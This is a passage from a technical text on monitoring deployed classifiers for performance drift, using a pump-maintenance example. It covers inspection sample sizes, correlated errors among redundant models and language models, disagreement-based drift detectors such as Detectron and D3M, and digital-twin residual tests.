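| 68% | 13 |
| 90% | 160 |
| 93% | 850 |
| 94% | 3,200 |

An engineer who tests every month needs more than this, or must accept more false alarms. For the original classifier, which is 88% accurate, 100 random inspections estimate accuracy to within about 6 percentage points, and 400 to within about 3. The factory's 100 monthly inspections are therefore easily enough to detect a very large drop in accuracy, but far too few to detect a one-point decline.

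Random inspections are also inefficient for finding a fault confined to a small group. Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can hide a decline in particular groups of patients. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on one make of pump that accounts for 5% of the total. Overall accuracy falls by only 2.25 points, which takes about 700 random inspections to detect. Five inspections of that make would be enough if the engineer knew to check it. A sensible plan is to inspect some pumps of every kind, and more of those with unusual readings or doubtful predictions. The engineer must then correct for the uneven sampling when estimating overall accuracy. If pumps with doubtful predictions are four times as likely to be inspected as the rest, each one inspected should count a quarter as much.

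## How often redundant models fail together

A hundred inspections a month cover only some of the pumps, but a second model can check the classifier's answer on all of them. Engineers have used redundancy for decades in aircraft and railway signals, running several components on the same task so that one can make up for another's mistakes. Redundancy doesn't help when the components make the same mistake on the same case, called a *common-mode failure*.

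### Voting and comparing

Three or more components can vote. If one of three pump classifiers is wrong and the other two are right, the system still gives the right answer and keeps running. But voting can hide that one model has started to fail, so the system should record the outvoted answers too.

Two components can't form a majority, but a system can compare their answers. If they differ, one of them is wrong, but the system can't tell which, so it needs something safe to do next. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs on separate microprocessors. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. On part of the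 Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. For the pumps, a disagreement could trigger an inspection.

Comparing two models cannot detect an error when both give the same wrong answer. The pump classifier has only two possible answers, so two classifiers that are both wrong about the same input always agree.

### Making the models different

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss several ways to make redundant components fail on different cases. Applied to the pumps, they would be:

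- *Training data*. One classifier learns from this factory's records and the other from another factory's. Gaps in one set of records then affect only one model, but if both factories use the same flawed inspection rule, both models learn the flaw.
- *Architecture*. A neural network and a decision tree learn from the same records. They may treat unusual readings differently, but wrong labels mislead them both.
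- *Sensors*. One model uses temperature and vibration, and the other uses the current drawn by the pump's motor. A faulty thermometer then misleads only the first.
- *Method*. A rule written by an engineer, such as "flag any pump that vibrates more than the manufacturer allows", runs beside the learned model. A digital twin can also serve as a dissimilar reference.

### Why separately built models fail together

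Redundant models usually fail together more often than the product of their error rates would suggest. If each of two classifiers is wrong on 5% of readings, that product is 0.25%. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why joint failures are usually more frequent than this, even when the teams that build the components never communicate.

Imagine all the models that different teams might build for the task, and let t(x) be the chance that a model drawn at random from them errs on input x. Two models drawn separately both err on that input with probability t(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

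P(both err) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

E[t] is the average error rate, and Var(t) is the variance of t across inputs, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread. Because a variance can't be negative, multiplying the error rates gives the lowest possible rate of failing together, which is correct only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 10% of pump readings are hard, perhaps because they come from pumps that are just starting up:

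| Readings | Share of readings | t | One given model errs | Both err |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 10% | 0.41 | 4.1% | 1.68% |
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | | 5.0% | 1.69% |

Both models err on 1.69% of readings, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. When the first model errs, the second also errs about 34% of the time, because the reading is probably hard.

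The *disagreement rate*, the share of cases on which the two classifiers differ, is 2 × (5% − 1.69%) = 6.62%. In 1,000 readings, the first classifier makes about 50 mistakes. Comparing the two classifiers flags about 66 readings, of which 33 are the first classifier's mistakes and 33 are the second's. The first classifier's other 17 mistakes go unnoticed because the second makes them too, whereas only two or three would go unnoticed if the errors were independent.

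Correlated errors also make majority voting less effective. The probability that at least two of three models err on an input is 3t² − 2t³, which averages 3.7% here. Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.7%, whereas it would reduce it to 0.7% if the errors were independent.

Adding models can even make a vote less accurate. If t is 0.60 on the hard readings instead of 0.41, a single model errs on 6.9% of all readings, a vote of three on 6.5%, a vote of five on 6.8%, and a vote of seven on 7.1%. With very many models, the error rate approaches 10%, because the majority is wrong on almost every hard reading. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in some of their examples. In a milder example, each program failed twice in 10,000 runs on average. If the programs had failed independently, five would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion, but with uneven difficulty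 17 were needed. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the spread of difficulty, because nobody had measured it.

The formula gives the average over all possible pairs of models, so a particular pair may do better or worse. An engineer can check a pair on labelled cases. If two classifiers are wrong on F₁ and F₂ of T inspected pumps, and their errors are independent, the expected number of pumps that both get wrong is F₁F₂/T. If each makes 25 mistakes in 500 random inspections, the expected number is 1.25, whereas the figures in the table would give eight or nine.

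Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to components built by different methods, and showed that this makes simultaneous failure less likely. If methods A and B each have their own t, then

P(both err) = E[t_A] · E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B)

The covariance is large when the same inputs are hard for both methods. Suppose the engineer's vibration rule also errs on 5% of readings, and a tenth of readings are hard for it. If these are the same readings that are hard for the classifier, the joint error rate is still 1.69%. If half of them are the same, the rate is 0.89%. If none are, it is 0.09%, which is lower than if the errors were independent. A second method is therefore most useful when it works well on the readings that are hard for the first, even if it is no more accurate overall.

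### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs fail independently in *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification that would use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student received 15 example inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

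The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. More than half of these cases involved at least three programs, and in two cases eight failed at once.

Separating the teams by 3,000 miles did not prevent shared mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student left out the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

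Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about 1990, reports an average of about 700 failures per million cases for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three that voted. Based on the programs' individual failure counts, the rate for groups of three would have been about one per million if the programs had failed independently, so assuming independence would have underestimated it by a factor of about 40.

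The reply answers criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a casual development process and too few acceptance tests, and argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

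Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier experiments by Avizienis's group for which failure rates were known. The six-language study had reported no failure rates and had not tested independence. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The study's 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers little room to differ.

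The best evidence in the dispute is a later experiment led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, it used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one their critics recommended, and one of those critics was on the team. Its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, although votes of three programs failed about a thirtieth as often as single programs. Critics fairly objected that Knight and Leveson's programs were short and written by students, but the critics' own experiments had the same limitations. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one program they tested, and accepted that voting might still reach a required reliability with more versions.

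In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The main cause was a single geometry mistake. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

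Ron and colleagues report that voting in groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all individual failures. About 68% of the triples never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The other triples failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting removed the isolated mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one.

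Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. Using different models made much more difference than using different languages or prompts.

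### Shared errors between language models

The pump classifiers have only two answers to choose from. When a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so comparison has another chance to reveal the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this chance is lost. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and counted how often a pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

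| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A buyer can't always tell which models are alike. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

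Even unrelated models can give the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how strongly each question draws wrong models to the same answer. The correction helps show whether two models are related. The uncorrected rate is better for an engineer who wants to catch errors by comparing models' outputs or taking a vote, because a shared wrong answer can defeat either check whatever its cause.

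Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark another's answers. The marking model overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. The provisional labels in the previous section need correcting for the same reason.

Later studies found similar problems on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The vote weighted weak and strong models equally, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

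*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is loose. Part of any such correlation also comes from chance events rather than shared flaws. If two forecasters both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical however it lands.

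Estimating quantities avoids that problem because the right answer is fixed. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Models from the same family did not have distinguishably more similar errors than other models, so choosing models from different families would have helped little. An audit for wrong answer keys, which can make models seem to fail together, flagged only 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the average errors very little.

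Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the models in a larger group fail together. Suppose each of three pump classifiers errs on 5% of readings and each pair errs together on 1.69%. The share on which all three err could be anything from zero to 1.69%. (The hard and easy readings in the earlier table give 0.69%.) Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 language models failed together on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Neither voting nor any other way of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those problems. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems on which every model failed, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

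All these measurements come from language models, which tend to learn from much the same public text. Two pump classifiers trained on different factories' records might share fewer errors, but an engineer would have to measure that on labelled pump data.

### Diversity as one layer of protection

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that there is no feasible way to show that components fail independently, but they still recommend using diverse components. They regard a learned component as too poorly understood to provide the confidence a critical system needs, so they put other components around it to catch its failures. If two components each fail once in 10,000 uses, multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in 100 million. They call this argument naive because some situations are hard for every component. Their example is a self-driving car in San Francisco that struck and dragged a pedestrian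 after another car had thrown her into its path. They doubt that any training set would have included such an event.

Testing can't establish such a low rate either. By their rule of thumb, a system that has run 100 million times without failing has only about an even chance of running another 100 million times without failing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability.

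Bloomfield and Rushby instead propose *defence in depth*, modelled on nuclear power stations. An operational system runs the reactor efficiently. A separate limitation system intervenes if the reactor moves towards the edge of its safe range, and a simple, thoroughly checked shutdown system stops the reactor if the others fail. The safety case depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system can make costly emergency shutdowns rarer even if some of its failures coincide with those of the operational system.

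For the pumps, the first two layers could be the classifier and a second model, with a mechanic inspecting the pump whenever they disagree. The last layer could be a switch with its own vibration sensor that stops a pump before vibration destroys it. Based on the earlier figures, the second model would catch about two-thirds of the classifier's mistakes, so the switch would have to stop fewer pumps.

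The layers protect each other only to the extent that they differ. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a car's safety system can't protect a pedestrian if it relies on the main system's picture of the road and the pedestrian is missing from it. Different sensors aren't enough either if the system combines their data badly. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the system kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never correctly predicted her path.

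The pump factory's three layers could also fail together. The new seals described earlier can leak without shaking the pump, so if both models use temperature and vibration, all three layers could miss the leak. Adding more models that use the same readings wouldn't help, but a moisture sensor under the pump might.

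## Disagreement between models as a sign of drift

An engineer who runs two models on every reading can also record how often they disagree. The engineer can then compare this week's disagreement rate with the rate from a period of satisfactory performance, without needing labels.

### The normal level, the window and the alarm

The two pump classifiers from the previous section each misclassify 5% of readings, and they disagree on 6.6%. The engineer measures this normal level of disagreement by running both models on readings from a satisfactory period that neither was trained on. Models usually agree more on their training data than on new data, so a baseline taken from the training data would be too low and would cause false alarms from the first week.

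With 500 independent readings a week, the pair would normally disagree on about 33, and that number would typically vary by five or six by chance. An alarm set at 48 or more disagreements would go off by chance in about 0.7% of weeks, or roughly once in three years. A four-week window would be less noisy, but three ordinary weeks would dilute a change that began in the fourth. Instead of using a fixed window, the engineer can also feed each reading into a CUSUM as "agree" or "disagree".

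### Two drifts and the same pair of classifiers

As before, 10% of readings are hard, and each model errs on 41% of those and 1% of the easy ones. The two therefore disagree on 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 48.4% of hard readings and 2.0% of easy ones. Suppose hard readings become three times as common. The disagreement rate is then

0.30 × 48.4% + 0.70 × 2.0% = 15.9%

and each model's error rate rises from 5% to 13%. The pair now disagrees on about 80 of the week's 500 readings, far more than the 48 that trigger an alarm.

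The disagreement record is useful here mainly because it grows quickly. For an average run length of 10,000 cases, Lorden's formula gives a CUSUM detection delay of about 180 readings if it monitors disagreements and about 190 labelled cases if it monitors errors. The evidence per case is almost the same, but 180 readings arrive in two or three days, while labelling 190 cases by inspection takes about two months.

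Disagreement is much less useful when the correct answers change. Suppose the factory revises its inspection rule so that the correct answer reverses on every hard reading. The models give the same answers as before, so they still disagree on 6.6% of readings. Each model was wrong on 41% of the hard readings and is now wrong on the other 59%, which raises its error rate to 6.8%.

If the readings change too, disagreement can fall as error rises. Suppose the factory fits dampers to the pumps that give hard readings. The dampers hide the vibration but wear out the bearings, so both models pass all of these pumps, though they all need maintenance. The models now disagree only on easy readings.

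| | Each model's error rate | Disagreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfactory period | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Hard readings rise from 10% to 30% | 13.0% | 15.9% |
| Correct answers reverse on hard readings | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Dampers make both models wrong on all hard readings | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| Hard readings disappear | 1.0% | 2.0% |

An engineer who also set an alarm for 20 or fewer disagreements a week would almost certainly detect the effect of the dampers in the first full week. But the disagreement rate would fall almost as far if the hard readings disappeared, and that would be a good change. Only inspections would show which of the two had happened.

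Even without labels, the disagreement rate between two models sets a minimum for their average error rate. If each case has one correct answer, at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. At 15.9% disagreement, that minimum is about 8%. It holds under any kind of drift. The disagreement rate does not set a matching maximum. With the dampers, the minimum is 0.9%, but the true error rate is 10.9%.

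### When disagreement equals error

For some neural networks, disagreement comes close to the error rate itself. If two networks each err on a share ε of cases, their disagreement rate could in principle be anything from zero to 2ε. Nakkiran and Bansal had found that it was close to ε for pairs of networks trained on separate data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, showed that this nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting point or in the order of the training examples. These are their averages for networks trained on 10,000 of the small CIFAR-10 photographs:

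| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and starting point | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting point only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

"Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement" proves that the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate, on average, if the networks are calibrated as a group. They are calibrated in this sense if, when 80% of the networks that the training procedure could produce choose an answer, that answer is right 80% of the time. Suppose 80% of such classifiers would flag a certain set of pump readings as showing a need for maintenance. Two classifiers drawn at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these readings. If the group is calibrated, 80% of the pumps need maintenance, and a random classifier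 misses 20% of those. The other 20% of the pumps are healthy, and it wrongly flags 80% of those. Its error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%.

The invented pump classifiers are not calibrated in this sense. On each hard reading, 59% of them choose the right answer, so the majority is always right, whereas calibration would require it to be right 59% of the time. The group is therefore underconfident, and the disagreement rate (6.6%) overstates the error rate (5%). With the dampers, the classifiers all choose the same wrong answer on the hard readings, so disagreement greatly understates error.

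Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on pictures in one style (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general collection of photographs, disagreement stayed roughly equal to error except when going from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. They call these observations preliminary.

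Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. An engineer needs labels to check whether the networks are calibrated on new data, and could use those labels to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the objection. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement rate equals the error rate that the networks, as a group, predict for themselves. Disagreement is therefore closely related to the confidence-based estimates described earlier, and drift can make it unreliable in the same way.

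To test whether calibration survives drift, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs from another collection. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement between the networks, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Even so, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate, but a much weaker reason not to inspect more pumps when disagreement rises.

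### Detectron: training models to disagree

Two ordinary models may agree on unfamiliar readings only because they learned similar patterns. *Detectron*, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) present in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead trains new models to disagree with the deployed one wherever they can while still fitting the training data. They can often do this on unfamiliar readings, but not on familiar ones, where changing an answer would also make them get training cases wrong.

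1. Take a batch of n unlabelled live cases. Train a new model of the same type as the deployed one to give the correct answers on the training data and to differ from the deployed model on the batch. Stop early if its performance on held-out reference data falls by more than 5%.
2. Set aside the live cases on which the new model differs from the deployed one, and train another model to differ on the rest. Use at most five models.
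3. Record the share of the batch set aside.
4. To set the threshold, repeat these steps 100 times on batches of n held-out reference cases. Raise an alarm if the live share exceeds the 95th percentile of the 100 results.

Suppose n is 20 for the pumps. If the new models differ on at most 6 of the 20 readings in 95 of the 100 reference rounds, but on 11 of this week's 20 readings, the monitor raises an alarm.

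The training in step 1 adds a penalty for each live case to the usual loss on the training data. If the deployed model chose class f out of K classes, and the new model gives class c a probability p_c, the penalty is

−1/(K − 1) × Σ ln(p_c), summed over every class except f

The penalty is smallest when the new model spreads its probability evenly over the classes the deployed model did not choose. With two classes, it is the ordinary loss with the deployed model's answer flipped. Each penalty has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so contradicting the deployed model on the whole batch counts slightly less than getting one more training case right.

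The reference rounds are essential because a flexible network can be trained to disagree with another model on almost any input. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the new models for too long, disagreement approached 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

Another version uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. It averages the probabilities from the deployed model and the new models, computes the entropy of that average for each case, and uses a KS test to compare the entropies of live and reference cases. The threshold again comes from reference rounds.

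Detectron needs the training data and has to train up to five models every time it tests a batch. It also assumes covariate shift and, like any method without labels, would miss a revised inspection rule that left the readings unchanged.

### D3M: monitoring without the training data

Nguyen and colleagues designed *D3M* (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid Detectron's retraining and ignore harmless drift. It replaces Detectron's newly trained models with random variations of the deployed model.

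1. *Train.* Build the classifier with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over each class's score instead of a single score. The classifier's official answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. *Calibrate.* Draw a batch of held-out reference cases. Sample scores for each case and use them to draw a random answer. Do this 5,000 times for the whole batch, and keep the highest rate at which a set of random answers differs from the official ones. Repeat with 1,000 batches.
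3. *Deploy.* Compute the same maximum for a live batch of the same size. Raise an alarm if it reaches the top 10% of the 1,000 reference values.

This procedure draws the scores separately for each case, so the maximum depends on how unsure the network is about each case in the batch, not on whether another model could fit the training data and give different answers. In practice, D3M seems closer to monitoring the network's own confidence than to comparing models. It would probably miss drift that leaves the network confident but wrong.

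Both teams tested their methods on drifts that were known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from different hospitals, a new set of photographs that imitates CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table gives the percentage of drifted batches that each method detected, for batches of 10 and 50 cases:

| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photos, 10 | Photos, 50 | Slides, 10 | Slides, 50 |
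| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier's output probabilities, KS tests | 13 | 46 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |
| Domain classifier | 15 | 98 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 45 | 100 | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

Detectron works well on small batches. With batches of 10 slides, it detected 97% of the drifted batches, while the best of the other methods Ginsberg and colleagues tried, a version of MMD with a learned kernel, detected 42%. Detectron's advantage shrinks as batches grow, and on the heart data the domain classifier matched it at about 40 patients.

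The comparison in the table favors D3M, because D3M ran with a false-alarm rate of up to 10% and the other methods with 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also compare it only with the disagreement version of Detectron and leave out the entropy version, which is usually stronger. D3M's results varied a lot between training runs when batches were small. With batches of 20 heart patients, its detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With batches of 200, the rate was at least 99% on all three datasets.

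As claimed, D3M needs no training data after deployment, because the monitor keeps only the network and the 1,000 reference values and never retrains anything. But much of the work must be done before deployment. The engineer has to build or refit the classifier with the special last layer, which rules out most bought-in products, and then find settings that work. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings that gave few false alarms on reference data and the highest detection rate on the drifted data. A factory can't choose settings by detection rate, because it has no examples of the drift it wants to detect. They also kept only training runs whose false-alarm rate on fresh reference data was below 10%, a check that a factory could and should copy.

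The evidence that D3M ignores harmless drift is thinner, since it comes from one dataset. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days was tested on each half-year up to 2021, and its performance hardly changed. D3M raised few alarms, close to its 5% target in this test, and fewer than the other methods. To check that D3M was not simply insensitive, the researchers trained another model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change. A harder test would use a large but harmless change, such as the rotated objects in *Failing Loudly*.

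The mathematical guarantee against needless alarms also covers only an idealised version of D3M, which searches through all classifiers that are accurate enough on the old data. A drift counts as harmful if any of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old. So if the deployed model is right about a new make of pump, but an equally good classifier could have been wrong, the drift still counts as harmful. According to the paper, most drifts would meet this definition with very flexible models. The guarantee is therefore weakest for large neural networks.

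The theory also assumes that there is no concept drift. Even under this assumption, the method can't detect some harmful drifts, however large the batch. It misses them when the accurate classifiers already disagree with the deployed model at least as much on the old data as they can on the new data. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer other classifiers can match its accuracy on the old data.

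### Second opinions on brain scans

A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it or see its confidence, but it can run other models beside it. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this at Stanford with a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Their *ensembled monitoring model* consists of five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public scans. Each network gives a yes or no on whether the scan shows bleeding, and the monitor reports how many of the five agree with the product.

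They tested it on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five networks agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

When at least one network disagreed, the product was wrong 35% of the time, compared with 9% when all five agreed. Disagreement picked out about three-quarters of the product's errors. The other 138 were common-mode failures, in which the product and all five networks made the same mistake. The paper's totals imply that 117 of these were missed haemorrhages, the more dangerous kind of error, and the bleeding was typically very faint. A radiologist reassured by the agreement would have had less reason to look again. The maker has not disclosed the product's training data, some of which may overlap with the public scans used to train the five networks.

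A single dissent is too common to justify a warning on every such scan. With advice from radiologists, Fang and colleagues set different thresholds for the product's two answers. If it reported a haemorrhage, they advised lower confidence when at most two of the five networks agreed. If it reported none, they did so only when all five disagreed. They then assumed that a radiologist would re-read each of these scans and always get it right:

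| Share of scans with a haemorrhage | Product reports one: relative gain in accuracy | Needless reviews | Product reports none: relative gain in accuracy | Needless reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the warnings are worthwhile only at the 30% level for scans the product passes as clear. Their comparison gives equal weight to a percentage point of accuracy and a percentage point of needless reviews. But a missed haemorrhage can kill, whereas a needless review takes a few minutes, so a hospital might reasonably want the warnings at lower levels too.

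More networks helped, though the gains in finding errors largely levelled off at four or five. More training data also helped, up to about 10,000 scans.

All of these results concern single scans. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement by the day, week or month and treat a change in its distribution as a sign of drift, but they did not test this. On 45% of the test scans, at least one network disagreed, so disagreement on one scan is not evidence of drift. The hospital would need a separate alarm rule, for which it would have to measure its own normal rate of disagreement and look for departures from it, as with the pumps.

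By the study's counts, such a monitor would miss a rise in the share of scans with a haemorrhage. At least one network disagreed on 43% of scans with a haemorrhage and 46% of scans without. Suppose the share with a haemorrhage rises from 5% to 30%, as it might if the hospital started to use the product on sicker patients, and nothing else changes. The product misses 40% of haemorrhages but wrongly flags only 4% of clear scans, so its error rate would rise from about 6% to 15%. The share of scans with any disagreement would fall slightly, from 45.7% to 45.0%. The hospital could still detect the change without labels by tracking the share of scans the product flags, which would triple from 6.5% to 20.5%.

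## How a digital twin serves as a comparator

A digital twin that is kept up to date with data from a particular pump can predict that pump's readings, whereas a second classifier produces another prediction of whether the pump needs maintenance. The twin calculates how hot the pump should be now from the motor's load and the room temperature. A monitor can compare this figure with the measured temperature within seconds, without needing a label.

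### What a twin consists of

Thelen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin*, divide a twin into five parts. For a pump they would be:

- The *physical system*: the pump and its sensors.
- The *digital system*: equations for the pump's heat and vibration, with this pump's own values for quantities such as the friction in its bearings.
- The *updating engine*, which corrects those values and the model's current state from live measurements. This correction is called *synchronisation*.
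- The *prediction engine*, which runs the corrected model forward.
- *Optimisation*, which improves the other four, for example by choosing which data to collect or when to service the pump.

They also distinguish a twin from two simpler arrangements. With a *digital model*, people transfer data by hand, if at all. With a *digital shadow*, data flow automatically from the machine to the model. With a twin, something also flows back, such as a control signal or a maintenance order. A monitor needs only the flow from machine to model, so a digital shadow would be enough for most of the comparisons below.

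The term is often used loosely, however. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also requires a two-way connection, but gives Google Maps as a familiar example. In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) checked their own laboratory crane against three published definitions. The crane fully met only the least strict one, which requires a model, a growing set of data from the real system, and a way to adjust the model to fit those data.

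A twin's usefulness for monitoring depends on which aspects of the machine it models. Thelen and colleagues give the example of a shaft that can fail from fatigue or from extreme torque. A twin that models only fatigue gives no warning of a torque failure. Similarly, a pump twin that predicts only temperature and vibration can't reveal a leak that changes neither.

### One comparison, step by step

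The *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is a standard way to keep a model in step with noisy measurements. It combines the model's prediction with each new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. It also supplies the expected spread that a monitor needs to judge a difference. For one temperature reading, the cycle goes like this:

1. *Measure.* The thermometer reads 71.2 °C. The monitor also records the motor's load and the room temperature.
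2. *Synchronise.* The twin starts from its latest estimate of the pump's state, which the filter corrected after the previous reading.
3. *Predict.* From that state, the load and the room temperature, the twin predicts a reading of 70.0 °C.
4. *Form the residual*, the observed value minus the predicted one: 71.2 − 70.0 = 1.2 °C.
5. *Scale it.* The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and the thermometer's noise one of 0.4 °C. Their variances add up to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the residual's expected standard deviation is 0.5 °C. This residual is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 standard deviations.
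6. *Test it.* The square of 2.4 is 5.76. If the twin is right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the squared value exceeds 3.84 for 5% of readings and 6.63 for 1%.
7. *Signal.* A monitor with a 95% limit raises an alarm. One with a 99% limit records the residual and continues.

In symbols, let y be the measurement and ŷ the prediction, P the variance of the prediction and R that of the sensor noise. The filter's normalised residual test uses

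d² = (y − ŷ)² / (P + R)

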